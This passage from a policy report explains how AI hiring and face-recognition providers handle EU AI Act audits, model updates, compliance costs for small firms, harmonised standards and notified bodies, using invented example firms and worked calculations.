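The screener's purpose and functions stay the same, so the decision depends on tests. Firm A runs its 4,000 test CVs through both models while both are still available. In the earlier reruns, about 1% of CVs (40 of 4,000) crossed the shortlisting threshold by chance. With the new model, 240 cross it, so the change is affecting decisions about real applicants even if the averages look similar. Experienced recruiters should read a sample of those 240.

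The new model shortlists 520 of 2,000 men and 470 of 2,000 women, a gap of 2.5 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from −0.2 to 5.2 points, just past Firm A's limit of 5, so the result is inconclusive and the firm can't release the update under its own rule. If the gap stayed at 2.5 points, the model would need about 2,400 CVs from each sex to pass. Firm A should use a fresh set of at least that size, because adding CVs to the old set until the model passes would make it more likely to pass by chance.

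If the new test passes, Firm A releases the update, revises its documentation and shows the auditor the records at the next surveillance audit. It also keeps the old model's scores on the test CVs, so that it can compare every later model with the version it originally assessed. Other changes need different treatment:

| Change | Retest | Certification body | New EU assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
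| New colours on the results page | No | No notice | No |
| Planned model switch, results within limits | Full test suite | Reviews it at the next audit | Probably not |
| Document reader updated | Reader and screener together | Reviews it at the next audit | Only if the screener's compliance changes |
| Customer sets a threshold outside the tested range | At that threshold | Reviews it at the next audit | Possibly |
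| Screener starts to analyse video interviews | New tests for video | Ask whether the certificate's scope covers it | Very likely |
| Screener starts to rank staff for promotion | New tests on staff data | Ask whether the certificate's scope covers it | Very likely |

The document reader is on the list because a change to one system may affect others linked to it. In CERRE's hospital example, one provider improves its system's risk score, and another vendor's warning system that uses the score may then work less well, although nobody has changed it. Thresholds are on the list because a customer can change a hiring tool's risks by adjusting its settings, without changing any code.

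Under ISO's rules, a certified firm must promptly report changes that could affect its management system, such as a new owner or a major change to its processes. A model switch that follows the approved procedure doesn't normally need to be reported. If Firm A has to repeat the EU assessment, it does so itself. CERRE notes that the Commission's general guide to product rules lets the firm reuse tests on parts that the change does not affect.

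Firm B has less freedom because it must inform its notified body before introducing any change that could affect compliance, and the notified body decides whether a supplement to the certificate is enough. Annex VII sets no deadline for that decision, so a 90-day retirement notice from a supplier could leave Firm B without a version it may sell. It should negotiate a response time with the notified body and a longer notice period with the supplier.

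### A law that requires a public answer

In certification, the repair plan stays between the firm and its auditor, but the EU Digital Services Act, which regulates online services, makes the response public. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for a yearly independent audit. If the auditor's opinion is not "positive", the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timeframe, which an ISO auditor is not allowed to do.

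The company then has one month to adopt an audit implementation report, which sets out how it will carry out the recommendations, or why it won't and what it will do instead. It must publish both the report and the audit within three months of receiving the audit. Regulators, researchers and the next year's auditor can read its reasons for rejecting any recommendation.

Illinois requires less of developers after an audit. The law firm Cooley explains that the state's auditors of frontier developers give recommendations where appropriate, but it lists no duty to respond to them. Neither law applies to a company like Firm A, but the firm could still send its main customer a one-page response to each audit.

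### Whether audits lead to repairs

The best-known evidence from AI is a re-test of face-analysis products. In 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested how well three commercial products classified people's sex, using 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. All three did worst on darker-skinned women. The researchers named the companies when they published the results in 2018. That August, Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test and added two companies that the first audit had left out. *Actionable Auditing* (2019) reports these error rates for darker-skinned women:

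| Company | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies named in the first audit released new versions within seven months. Amazon and Kairos, which were not named, performed much worse in 2018 than Microsoft and Face++, which suggests that the audit made a difference. The study can't prove this, since nobody knows how Amazon and Kairos performed in 2017 and the named companies may have planned improvements anyway. The named companies had also seen what kind of photographs the test used, so their products may have improved less on other faces.

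*AI Auditing* (Birhane and colleagues, 2024) reviewed audits from inside and outside universities and found that only some led to accountability. New York City makes employers publish bias audits of their hiring tools, but *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. Employers can decide that the law does not cover them, so a missing report doesn't necessarily show a violation. The law also sets no maximum disparity, so an employer may publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

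Stronger evidence comes from workplace safety. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 workplaces that California's safety agency had inspected at random with 409 similar ones that it had not. Injuries fell by 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces, with no detectable loss of jobs or sales. Because the agency chose workplaces at random, the inspections probably caused the improvement. But the inspectors could impose fines, whereas Firm A's auditor can only withhold a certificate, and fixing a missing signature prevents far less harm than guarding a dangerous machine.

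### The cost, and what happens when the money runs out

Few prices for AI audit follow-up are published, so these figures are estimates based on the report's assumed rate of 1,000 euros a day. Under international guidance on quality-management audits, a surveillance audit takes about a third as long as the first audit, and a renewal about two thirds as long. If Firm A's first audit took six days, two surveillance audits and a renewal would cost 8,000 euros. Hiring a reviewer for two days a year would add 6,000 euros, for a total of 14,000 euros over three years, or about 0.16% of revenue.

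Staff time matters more. Firm A might spend 16 days a year on this work, with four on its internal review, six on monitoring and six on two model switches. Most of that time comes from the four developers who build the product. A major finding costs extra. If stage 2 took four of the original six audit days, repeating it would cost another 4,000 euros.

If a firm runs out of money before it fixes the audit's findings, the consequences depend on whether it already has a certificate. A firm without one has to pay for another stage 2 audit if it doesn't fix a major finding within six months. A certified firm can ask for a suspension, during which its certificate is invalid. Suspensions usually last no more than six months, after which the certification body withdraws the certificate or narrows its scope. Dropping a minor product from the scope can be a sensible way to save money if the customer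 who asked for the certificate doesn't use that product. Studies of how often certificates lapse come mostly from other industries.

A provider can't suspend its duties under the AI Act to save money. Firm A would have no certificate to lose, and its screener would stay on sale with a known fault unless the firm or an authority acted. The audit report would also prove that the firm knew about the fault. Cooley warns frontier developers that audit findings may become evidence in investigations and lawsuits, and a small vendor's findings could be used the same way.

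The quickest safe response is often to remove the faulty feature. Firm A can reset a customer's threshold to the tested value in an afternoon, though this may annoy the customer. Finding the cause of a biased ranking might take months. If the firm closes, each EU state decides under Article 18 how the firm's technical documentation stays available to the authorities, but customers who keep running the software will have nobody to test the next model.

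## How firm size changes the cost and the rules

Firm A's follow-up audits and hired reviewer would cost about 14,000 euros over three years, or 0.16% of its revenue. A firm with 100 times the revenue might pay two or three times as much for the same services, a negligible share of its revenue. Much of the debate about auditing small developers is about whether the law should close this gap by exempting small firms, lightening their audits or helping them pay.

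### Fixed and variable costs

Some costs hardly depend on firm size. Firm A's staff need at least as long to read the rules as a multinational's lawyers do. Writing a procedure for approving releases takes about as long for 4 developers as for 400, and a certification audit has a minimum length.

Other costs grow with the firm. More staff means more training and more interviews for the auditor, and each high-risk system needs its own documentation, tests and monitoring. Risk also affects cost. Firm B may have to pay a notified body to assess its biometric system, while Firm A assesses its CV screener itself.

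A simple model leaves out staff and risk:

cost = F + v × n

Here F is the fixed cost, v is the cost per high-risk system and n is the number of such systems. Suppose that in the first year v is 20,000 euros and F is 60,000 euros, made up of 10,000 for reading the rules and classifying products, 40,000 for setting up the quality system, and 10,000 for the internal review and certification audit. These figures are invented, as is Firm C, which has 300 million euros in revenue and ten high-risk systems.

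| Case | Fixed part (euros) | Variable part (euros) | Total (euros) | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A, 1 system | 60,000 | 20,000 | 80,000 | 2.7% |
| Firm C, 10 systems | 60,000 | 200,000 | 260,000 | 0.09% |
| Firm C, 10 systems, fixed part five times larger | 300,000 | 200,000 | 500,000 | 0.17% |
| Firm C, 100 systems | 60,000 | 2,000,000 | 2,060,000 | 0.69% |

As a share of revenue, Firm A's burden is about 31 times Firm C's in the basic case, and still 16 times if a large company needs a much more elaborate quality system. Even if Firm C had 100 systems, a number proportional to its revenue, Firm A's burden would be nearly four times as large.

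In the model, halving the fixed cost would save each firm 30,000 euros, which is 38% of Firm A's bill but only 12% of Firm C's. Halving the cost per system would save Firm A 10,000 euros and Firm C 100,000. Shorter forms for each product would therefore save large companies more, unless the law reserves them for small ones.

### How long an audit takes

Certification bodies have limited discretion over the length of an ISO/IEC 42001 audit. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, has an annex on audit time and another with worked examples, according to iTeh's catalogue entry, *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025). Ireland's standards body, NSAI, explains that the certifier starts with the number of staff who work on the AI systems, then adjusts for the organisation and the systems.

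*Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*, a guide from the audit firm Sensiba, reproduces the starting figures for "AI producers", which design, develop, test and deploy products that use AI. The last column divides the days by the largest headcount in each band.

| Staff working on AI | Auditor days | Days per person |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 0.50 |
| 16–25 | 7 | 0.28 |
| 46–65 | 10 | 0.15 |
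| 126–175 | 13 | 0.07 |

An audit covering 175 people takes only 2.6 times as long as one covering 10, although the headcount is 17.5 times as large. If 12 of Firm A's 20 staff count toward the headcount, its audit takes six days, the length assumed so far. At 1,000 euros a day, that costs 6,000 euros, or 0.2% of its revenue. Firm C, with 175 people working on AI, would pay 13,000 euros, or 0.004% of its revenue.

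The length of the audit depends on the firm's role as well as its size. With 12 people, Firm A's audit takes four days if the certifier classes the firm as a developer or provider, and eight if it has several roles. The headcount includes support staff and contractors whose work affects the AI systems, with part-timers converted into full-time equivalents. Firm A should settle its role and headcount before it compares quotes.

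The Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* gives two days as the low end of the usual range for an annual surveillance audit, so a firm whose first audit took three and a half days would probably pay for more than the standard third of that time.

### What the quality system costs

Auditor fees are small compared with the cost of preparing, and nearly every published EU figure for that cost comes from one study. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues prepared it, *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, for the European Commission in April 2021, three years before the AI Act became law. They broke each planned requirement into activities, took the time for each from standard tables by Germany's statistical office, and checked the results with industry and against areas such as medical devices.

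For an AI product that cost 170,000 euros to develop, the estimate was 29,277 euros a year. Robustness and accuracy took the largest share (10,733 euros), followed by human oversight (7,764), documents and records (4,390), information for users (3,627) and training data (2,763). The total was expected to fall by about 36% by 2025, because firms would do some of this work anyway and would get faster at it. An outside examination of one product would add 16,800 to 23,000 euros.

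A new quality management system would cost far more. Setting one up would cost 193,000 to 330,000 euros and maintaining it 71,400 euros a year, though a firm could spread most of that over several products. If the model includes setup but not maintenance, Firm A would pay between 222,000 and 359,000 euros in its first year, or 7% to 12% of its revenue. Firm C would pay at most 623,000 euros for ten systems, or about 0.2% of its revenue.

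Those sums are probably too high for Firm A. At the 40 euros an hour used in a later Commission estimate, the yearly upkeep would pay for almost 1,800 hours of work, or one full-time employee, whereas Firm A planned for 16 staff days. A 20-person firm can run a much lighter system, though Firm A may have underestimated the work. The study also leaves out legal and consultancy fees, which are the greatest burden for a firm without its own lawyer.

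The quality system was the main subject of a public dispute in 2021. Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, warned that a typical small or mid-sized firm with a high-risk system would pay up to 400,000 euros. That is almost exactly the study's highest set-up cost plus one year of upkeep. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, calculated that a cost of this size would cut the profits of an average small or mid-sized firm, with 10 million euros in turnover and a 10% margin, by 40% (Voss, 2022).

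A Commission official called the 400,000 euro claim false, Tech Monitor reported. Commission staff said counting the quality system would be misleading because most companies making AI already had one, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). A medical-device manufacturer may already have one, but a young software company is least likely to, and Firm A had none when it began. Mueller's claim is also too broad because it refers to firms that "deploy" a high-risk system, whereas the duty to have a quality system falls on the provider.

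Haataja and Bryson (2021) point out in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* that the Commission's estimates leave out some of the costs in the study it commissioned, and they advise readers to treat the estimates and the study as separate sources. The difference is large for outside checks, which the Commission put at 3,000 to 7,500 euros. Intellera (2022), a consultancy, based its estimates for SMEs on the same study. Because the later figures draw on the same study, they do not confirm one another, and nobody can measure the real cost until firms have complied with the high-risk rules.

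### What the 2026 amendments save

When the Commission proposed the amendments that became law in July 2026, its staff put the savings at 297.2 to 433.2 million euros a year. European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) shows where the money would come from:

| Change | Estimated yearly saving (million euros) | Outcome in the final law |
|---|---|---|
| Drop firms' duty to train staff in AI | 222.75 | Lawmakers kept a softer duty |
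| Delay the high-risk rules until standards exist | 68–204 | Fixed later dates |
| Move some supervision from states to the AI Office | 3.7 | Adopted with exceptions |
| Extend SME documentation reliefs to small mid-caps | 2.5 | Adopted |
| Drop registration of exempt systems | 0.15 | Lawmakers kept a shorter form |

More than half of the upper total depended on a duty that still exists in some form, so the final law almost certainly saves less than that total. The estimated saving from the delay is based on the assumption that compliance costs 34% more without harmonised standards, a figure from a survey of 44 companies that had volunteered to comply early. Nearly half of them had more than 750 staff, and none had between 250 and 749, the range where most small mid-caps fall.

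The only item based on firm size accounts for less than 1% of the total. The staff assumed that 1,250 small mid-caps would each save 2,000 euros. But they also assumed that the EU has 38,000 small mid-caps, that 41% use AI, that a third of those develop it, and that the rules cover 10% of the developers. Those assumptions give about 520 firms and a saving of about 1 million euros. The figure of 1,250 matches them only if the 41% is left out.

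The working document gives no savings figure for the change that probably matters most to small firms, a simplified quality system for about 7,000 more of them. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) calls the Commission's savings estimates simplistic and one-sided, and warns that negative effects could outweigh the savings.

### Reliefs in the AI Act

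Besides offering a simplified documentation form and priority in sandboxes, the Act adjusts quality management, fees and fines to a firm's size. Article 17, as amended by the European Union's July regulation, requires a quality system that is proportionate to the provider's size but still rigorous enough for the AI system to comply. Firm A could describe its release procedure on one page and Firm C might need a manual, but someone would still have to approve each release.

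Article 63 also lets SMEs meet certain elements of the quality system in a simplified way. Before July, only microenterprises, with fewer than 10 staff, had this option. The Commission must still write guidelines on which elements qualify. The option excludes small mid-caps and any SME with a partner or linked enterprise. Under the EU's SME definition, another company usually becomes a partner when it holds 25% or more of the SME. A five-person start-up would lose the option if it sold 30% of its shares to an industrial group, but usually not if it sold them to a venture capital fund.

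Article 62 requires notified bodies to reduce their fees in proportion to the size of the provider and its market, but it doesn't set the size of the discount. Firm A pays no notified body fee. Half off the study's highest price for an examination would save Firm B 11,500 euros, which is small compared with the cost of a quality system. When the AI Office is responsible for the assessment, the provider directly pays the notified body that does the work.

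The limits on fines differ most by firm size. For most companies, the maximum is the higher of a fixed sum and a percentage of worldwide turnover, but for SMEs it is the lower of the two. The July regulation extended the lower limit to small mid-caps, except in fines for practices that the Act bans outright.

| Firm | Turnover (euros) | Maximum fine, banned practice (euros) | Maximum fine, breach of high-risk duties (euros) |
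|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A (SME) | 3 million | 210,000 | 90,000 |
| A small mid-cap | 100 million | 35 million | 3 million |
| Firm C | 300 million | 35 million | 15 million |

A small laboratory that trains its own general-purpose model gets less protection. Article 101 caps fines for makers of such models at 3% of turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, and the cap is no lower for SMEs. A laboratory with Firm A's revenue could in theory be fined five times its yearly revenue for breaching its duties as a model maker. Such a large fine is very unlikely because the Commission must keep fines proportionate, but investors may still ask about it.

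### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for model makers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security covers only models with systemic risk, meaning those capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Illinois.

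Signatories to that chapter must normally let qualified independent evaluators test the model, as well as testing it themselves. Firms of any size may skip the independent tests if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched early and found no qualified evaluator. If they found no evaluator, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable.

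The code has no separate exemption from external evaluation for small firms, but SMEs and small mid-caps may ask the AI Office for support or resources. Under the chapter, they should also have simpler ways to comply and may be excused from some reporting. How much this helps depends on the AI Office, because the code doesn't guarantee any specific funding or service. A small laboratory should ask for help before it sets a release date, since finding an evaluator may take longer than the evaluation.

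### Does small size mean small risk?

Exempting small firms makes most sense if their products do little harm. A company of 20 people probably has fewer users than a company of 2,000, and a failure at a large company can affect millions of people. A size limit is also easy to check.

For software, though, staff numbers are a poor guide to how many people a product affects. Suppose Firm A has 150 customers that each receive 4,000 applications a year, half of them from women. Its screener then scores 600,000 people, far more than a multinational would meaningfully affect by using AI to book its own meeting rooms. If the screener shortlisted women 5 percentage points less often than equally qualified men, 15,000 women a year would miss a shortlist.

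Clearview AI, a facial recognition company with a few dozen staff, had collected more than 30 billion photographs when the Dutch data protection authority fined it 30.5 million euros in 2024. Larger companies' products aren't always more accurate, either. In the 2018 re-test of face-analysis products, the start-up Kairos did much worse than Microsoft on darker-skinned women but better than Amazon. These few cases can't establish a trend, but they show that a small developer isn't always a minor risk.

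By the Commission's rough count, about 7,000 firms with 10 to 249 staff develop high-risk AI, so exempting all SMEs would exclude most of the providers that the AI Act is meant to cover. The Act classifies systems by use, which fits the evidence better than a limit on staff or revenue, but it treats a screening tool with one customer the same as one with 1,000 customers. A rule could combine use with the number of people affected, though a start-up would have to estimate that number before launch.

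### Exempt, scale or subsidise

Illinois exempts smaller developers from its audits. This spares them a fixed cost that they are least able to afford and reserves scarce auditors for the companies with the most powerful models. A five-person firm could spend the money on testing its product instead.

But the firm doesn't have to do so, and the people its product affects lose an outside check. A firm that outgrows the exemption also faces a sudden cost, which in the invented example is 80,000 euros for a firm with one system. ACT (2026), which lobbies for app developers, argues that suddenly facing full obligations can discourage companies from growing in the EU. It offers no data, but the incentive to stay small is real, and the July amendments reduce it by adding the small mid-cap category.

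ISO/IEC 42006 instead scales the audit to the size of the firm. Every certified company gets an outside audit, and bigger companies pay for longer ones. But shortening the audit saves little, because it is a small part of the total cost. Cutting Firm A's audit from six days to three would save 3,000 euros out of 80,000, less than 4%.

The auditor would also see less. In the earlier example of two faulty releases out of 12, cutting the sample from four releases to two would raise the chance of missing both faulty ones from 42% to 68%. Scaling down works better for the quality system, because a small firm can simplify its procedures and still keep the records an auditor needs.

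Subsidies help firms meet the requirements without changing them. The best argument for them is that job applicants benefit from a fair screening tool but pay nothing towards checking it. A subsidy can also cover the fixed cost, which is what puts small firms at a disadvantage. At the invented figure of 60,000 euros per firm, covering the full fixed cost for 7,000 firms would take 420 million euros, close to the Commission's upper estimate of one year's savings from the amendments.

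Taxpayers might reasonably object to grants that cover the running costs of commercial products, some of which aren't worth their cost. Firms might also buy more advice than they need. And if there are too few auditors, much of the money will go into higher fees, since grants don't increase the number of auditors.

A cheaper subsidy would pay once for work that every firm would otherwise repeat. If a public guide halved the 10,000 euros that each firm spends on reading and classification in the example, 7,000 firms would save a total of 35 million euros. The Spanish agency is attempting this with its guides and checklists, and public test sets could similarly reduce the cost of bias testing. This looks like the best first use of public money because it reduces the fixed cost without weakening the audit.

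### Do audits shut out start-ups?

Industry groups say that regulation drives out young firms, but they seldom measure the effect. The European AI Forum (EAIF, 2025) complains that start-ups have to build several overlapping notices and consent mechanisms to satisfy different EU laws. The complaint is plausible, but it concerns disclosure rules and includes no figures on firms that closed or never started.

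Asked about difficulties with the AI Act, 30% of the Commission's panel of SMEs named uncertainty about the Act's scope and which rules applied, 18% named access to standards, guidance or other tools, and 12% named a lack of resources. Clearer rules might therefore help more firms than money would. However, the panel had about 100 respondents and could not reach founders who had already given up or moved abroad.

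The best evidence on firms leaving a market comes from a different EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) examines 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. It finds that the regulation led about a third of available apps to exit, and that the entry of new apps fell by half. This is a serious warning about compliance costs in general, but it cannot show what an audit adds, because the regulation does not require routine independent audits. Making an app also costs much less than making a high-risk AI system, so app developers may give up more easily.

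The UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* notes that estimates of total compliance costs miss any disproportionate effect on SMEs and the costs that firms pass on to customers. Firm A could recover its 80,000 euros by charging each of its 150 customers about 530 euros more if its competitors faced the same rules, but not if they were exempt or sold outside the EU. A certificate may also bring in customers that would not otherwise buy from a company of 20 people.

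A start-up without customers cannot pass the cost on. If two founders had 100,000 euros in revenue, the same 80,000 euro compliance bill would take 80% of it. The AI Act's high-risk duties begin when they put their product on the market, however little it earns. Before then, Article 60 lets them test it in real conditions with a partner company under an approved plan, so they can find out whether anyone wants it before building the full quality system.

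## How unfinished standards and scarce auditors affect preparation

Preparation also depends on whether the audit criteria are settled and whether the firm can find an auditor in time. Neither is certain yet under the EU's AI Act. This uncertainty mostly means extra writing for Firm A, which assesses its CV screener itself, but it could keep Firm B's new face-recognition system off the market.

### What a settled standard changes

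Without a standard, a developer chooses its own criteria and has to persuade an auditor that they are reasonable. The verdict can depend on that choice. Suppose Firm A's bias test finds that its screener shortlists 500 of 2,000 men and 420 of 2,000 women. An auditor who used the four-fifths rule would pass the screener, because the women's rate is 84% of the men's. An auditor who used Firm A's own rule, which requires the whole confidence interval for the difference in rates to lie within 5 percentage points of zero, would call the result inconclusive. A customer comparing two vendors' reports might therefore think the products differ when only the auditors' criteria do.

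A standard that fixed the metric, the limit and the sample size would make the reports comparable, although it might fix a poor limit.

Once the European Commission cites a harmonised standard in the Official Journal, a provider that follows it gets a presumption of conformity with the requirements the standard covers. The Commission explains that this shifts the burden of proof to public authorities. If Firm B had followed a cited standard on logging and an authority doubted its event logs, the authority would have to show that the logs fell short of the Act. Without such a standard, Firm B has to explain why its logs are good enough.

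An authority can still rebut the presumption, which covers only the requirements that the standard covers. Each cited standard has an annex that matches its clauses to articles of the Act. CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, a law firm's commentary, explains that a provider must comply with the mandatory clauses, which use the word "shall". A firm that follows only part of a standard can't claim the presumption for all of it.

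### The first AI Act standard

In June 2021 the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21, a joint committee on AI. The Commission then asked for standards in ten areas. EN 18286 was the first to be ready. It covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires every provider of a high-risk system to have.

The committee issued the draft quality management standard for public comment on 30 October 2025, and the formal vote closed on 11 June 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026), CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission cited it. Arthur Cox confirms that providers who implement it are presumed to conform with Article 17.

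With EN 18286, Firm A can now build its quality system clause by clause and cite the standard, where before it would have had to justify its own design. But the standard covers only one area in ten, so CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* overstates its effect in saying that it "changes everything".

The Commission asked for a new standard because it considers the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 inconsistent with the Act's quality system. Many records, such as approvals, risk registers and internal reviews, will still serve both standards. Since Firm A is about to have its ISO/IEC 42001 system audited, it makes sense to mark each procedure now with the EN 18286 clause it satisfies and to list the clauses that have no procedure.

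### The standards still in preparation

The other drafts cover the requirements that apply to the AI system itself. Several of them combine areas from the Commission's list:

| Subject | AI Act | Draft | What Firm B must decide without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Article 9 | prEN 18228 | Which hazards to test, and how much remaining risk is acceptable |
| Data quality and bias | Article 10 | prEN 18284, prEN 18283 | How many faces from each group the test data need |
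| Logs, customer information, human oversight | Articles 12–14 | prEN 18229-1 | How two people should confirm a match before anyone acts on it |
| Accuracy and robustness | Article 15 | prEN 18229-2 | The highest acceptable rate of false matches |
| Cybersecurity | Article 15 | prEN 18282 | Which attacks the system must resist, such as a photograph held up to the camera |
| Conformity assessment | Article 43 | prEN 18285 | How an assessor will examine the evidence |

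The history of EN 18286 gives a rough idea of when these might be ready. The Slovenian edition of its draft, sampled in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), is dated 1 January 2026, about nine and a half months before the standard took effect. In iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* (2026), the Slovenian edition of the cybersecurity draft is dated 1 July 2026. At the same pace, that standard would take effect in mid-April 2027, seven and a half months before the rules apply to Firm B. One precedent is weak evidence, though, and a standard that sets limits on accuracy may cause more argument than one about procedures.

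The standards were already late when the EU postponed the high-risk rules. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures in October 2025 to finish them by the end of 2026, including permission to publish a draft directly after a favourable vote at the consultation stage. In the recitals of the July regulation, the EU attributes the postponement to late standards, common specifications and guidance, and to member states that were slow to set up authorities. It concludes that keeping the original date would have raised firms' costs too much.

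Lawmakers chose fixed dates, so another late standard will not postpone the rules again. The recitals say only that the Commission should have supporting measures in place "in due time".

Small firms have little influence on the draft standards. A company with four developers can't easily spare one for years of committee meetings, and a standard written mainly by large companies may assume a separate compliance department. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act* argues that the Act's consultation of other groups is non-binding, which lets large corporations dominate. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that on 27 November Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, called on the Commission to make the process more transparent.

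Outsiders have had some part in writing the standards. ANEC, which represents European consumers in standard-setting, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). The EU-backed StandICT programme has also paid over 7 million euros to more than 900 experts on digital standards, and its next call will focus on AI. The average payment was less than 8,000 euros, which might cover a few weeks of a developer's time.

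### Why the gap hurts Firm B most

Firm A may assess its own screener whether or not the standards exist, but Firm B may not. Under Article 43(1), the standards that count are those for Articles 8 to 15, and Firm B must use a notified body in any of these cases:

- There are no harmonised standards and no common specifications.
- Firm B has not applied the standards, or has applied only part of them.
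- Common specifications exist but Firm B has not applied them.
- The Commission has cited a standard with a restriction. The notified body then examines only the restricted part.

EN 18286 does not help Firm B qualify for self-assessment, because it covers Article 17 and not Articles 8 to 15. Firm B could follow every clause and still need a notified body. The standard would probably make that body's review of the quality system easier, since both would work from the same list of requirements.

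Firm B needs all the relevant standards to assess itself. Suppose these are the six drafts in the table that cover Articles 9 to 15, and that each has a 90% chance of being cited in time. If the delays were independent, the chance of having all six would be 0.9^6, or about 53%. One committee is writing them all, so the delays are probably correlated, which would raise the figure, but not above 90%, the chance for any single standard.

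The Commission can adopt common specifications if the standards miss its deadline or don't meet its request. These would also let Firm B assess itself. But they take time to write, and the July recitals list them among the delayed items.

### Whether to prepare now or wait

A firm that waits for finished standards may avoid redoing some of its preparation, but this saving is easy to overestimate. In an invented example, Firm B's preparation costs 40,000 euros in staff time, the finished standards would force it to redo 30% of this work, and its new system would earn a gross profit of 30,000 euros a month. Preparing now risks 12,000 euros of repeated work, which equals the profit from about 12 days of sales. If waiting would delay the launch by more than 12 days on average, Firm B should start now. Even if it had to redo everything, the break-even delay would be only 40 days.

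Waiting makes more sense if Firm B may never launch the product. With a 50% chance of abandoning it, the expected waste from preparing now is 26,000 euros (half of 40,000 plus half of 12,000). The expected profit lost to a delay halves, so the break-even point rises to about 52 days. A firm still looking for its first customer therefore has a much better case for waiting than one with signed orders.

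Firm B also has to allow time for the notified body. If it waits three months for a place and the assessment takes six, it must apply by 2 March 2027 to be ready on 2 December. Both durations are guesses, because the Act sets no time limit for the assessment. If the cybersecurity standard moves at the same pace as EN 18286, it might take effect in mid-April, after that deadline, so Firm B can't wait to see whether it will be allowed to assess itself. It should apply to a notified body and negotiate terms for withdrawing if the standards arrive in time.

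Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, a law firm's article from mid-2026, made the same case when eighteen months remained, citing the time firms need to audit existing systems, set up risk management and write documentation. Law firms sell help with this work, so their urgency warrants some skepticism, but only twelve months now remain.

Some of the work is also much safer to start than the rest:

| Firm B's work | If a standard differs from expectations | When to do it |
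|---|---|---|
| Event logs and incident records | Still useful, and impossible to recreate later | Now |
| Test images of volunteers | Still useful if the set is large and varied enough | Now |
| Raw match scores from each test | Firm B can recalculate results at a new threshold | Now |
| Pass limits and test reports | Needs revision | Draft now, finish after citation |
| Index of evidence by clause | Needs a new structure | After citation |

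Choosing the number of test images is an example of how to plan for an unknown limit. Suppose Firm B aims for no more than one false match in 10,000 comparisons between different people's faces. If a test finds no false matches, the true rate is very probably below 3 divided by the number of comparisons (the upper 95% limit), so the firm needs at least 30,000 comparisons. A trial with 300 volunteers gives 300 × 299 / 2 = 44,850 pairs of different people, which looks like enough.

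However, the system compares each visitor with everyone in a database. If the database holds 1,000 people, a false match rate of one in 10,000 would wrongly flag almost 10% of the visitors who aren't in it. A standard could reasonably demand one in 100,000, which would reduce this to about 1%. Firm B would then need 300,000 comparisons, or about 780 volunteers. It would need more in practice, because comparisons involving the same person are not independent, and more still if the limit applied to each ethnic group separately. Recruiting 1,000 people at the start would cost less than organising a second trial in the autumn of 2027.

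Firm B could also launch before the rules apply. The exemption for systems already on the market covers later units of the same type and model, so one lawful sale before 2 December 2027 would be enough until the design changes significantly. The postponement therefore gives firms a reason to launch early and then leave the design alone, which is awkward for face recognition, where a better matching algorithm may also be fairer. However, customers may refuse to buy a system that no outsider has examined.

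### How many notified bodies there are

In March 2026 the testing company DEKRA became the first organisation accredited for biometric AI systems under the Act, according to DEKRA's *Standards for Trustworthy and Compliant AI* (2026). Biometric Update's *DEKRA to conduct conformity assessment on high risk biometric systems* reports that the Dutch Accreditation Council granted the accreditation, which covers every kind of system in point 1 of Annex III, including Firm B's.

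Accreditation confirms that a company is competent to do the assessments. To become a notified body, the company also needs an EU state to designate it and notify the Commission, though the trade press often treats accreditation as the final step. The Commission and the other states can then object within two weeks if the notification includes an accreditation certificate, or within two months if it relies on other evidence. It is unclear how many bodies states have since designated for biometric systems. Firm B should check that the company is on the Commission's public list of notified bodies before signing a contract.

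A developer should also check which types of AI system an audit body is designated to assess. The July regulation introduced codes for these types, with one group for biometric systems, another for regulated products and a third for the underlying technology. A body that can assess an AI system in a lift may not be authorised to assess face recognition.

Lawmakers have temporarily allowed existing notified bodies to assess AI in regulated products. A body that already examines medical devices, for example, may also examine the AI in them for 18 months from 27 July 2026, provided its existing designation included checks of its independence and expertise. It must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The temporary power ends about six months before the high-risk rules for products begin, so manufacturers still need enough bodies to complete the full designation procedure.

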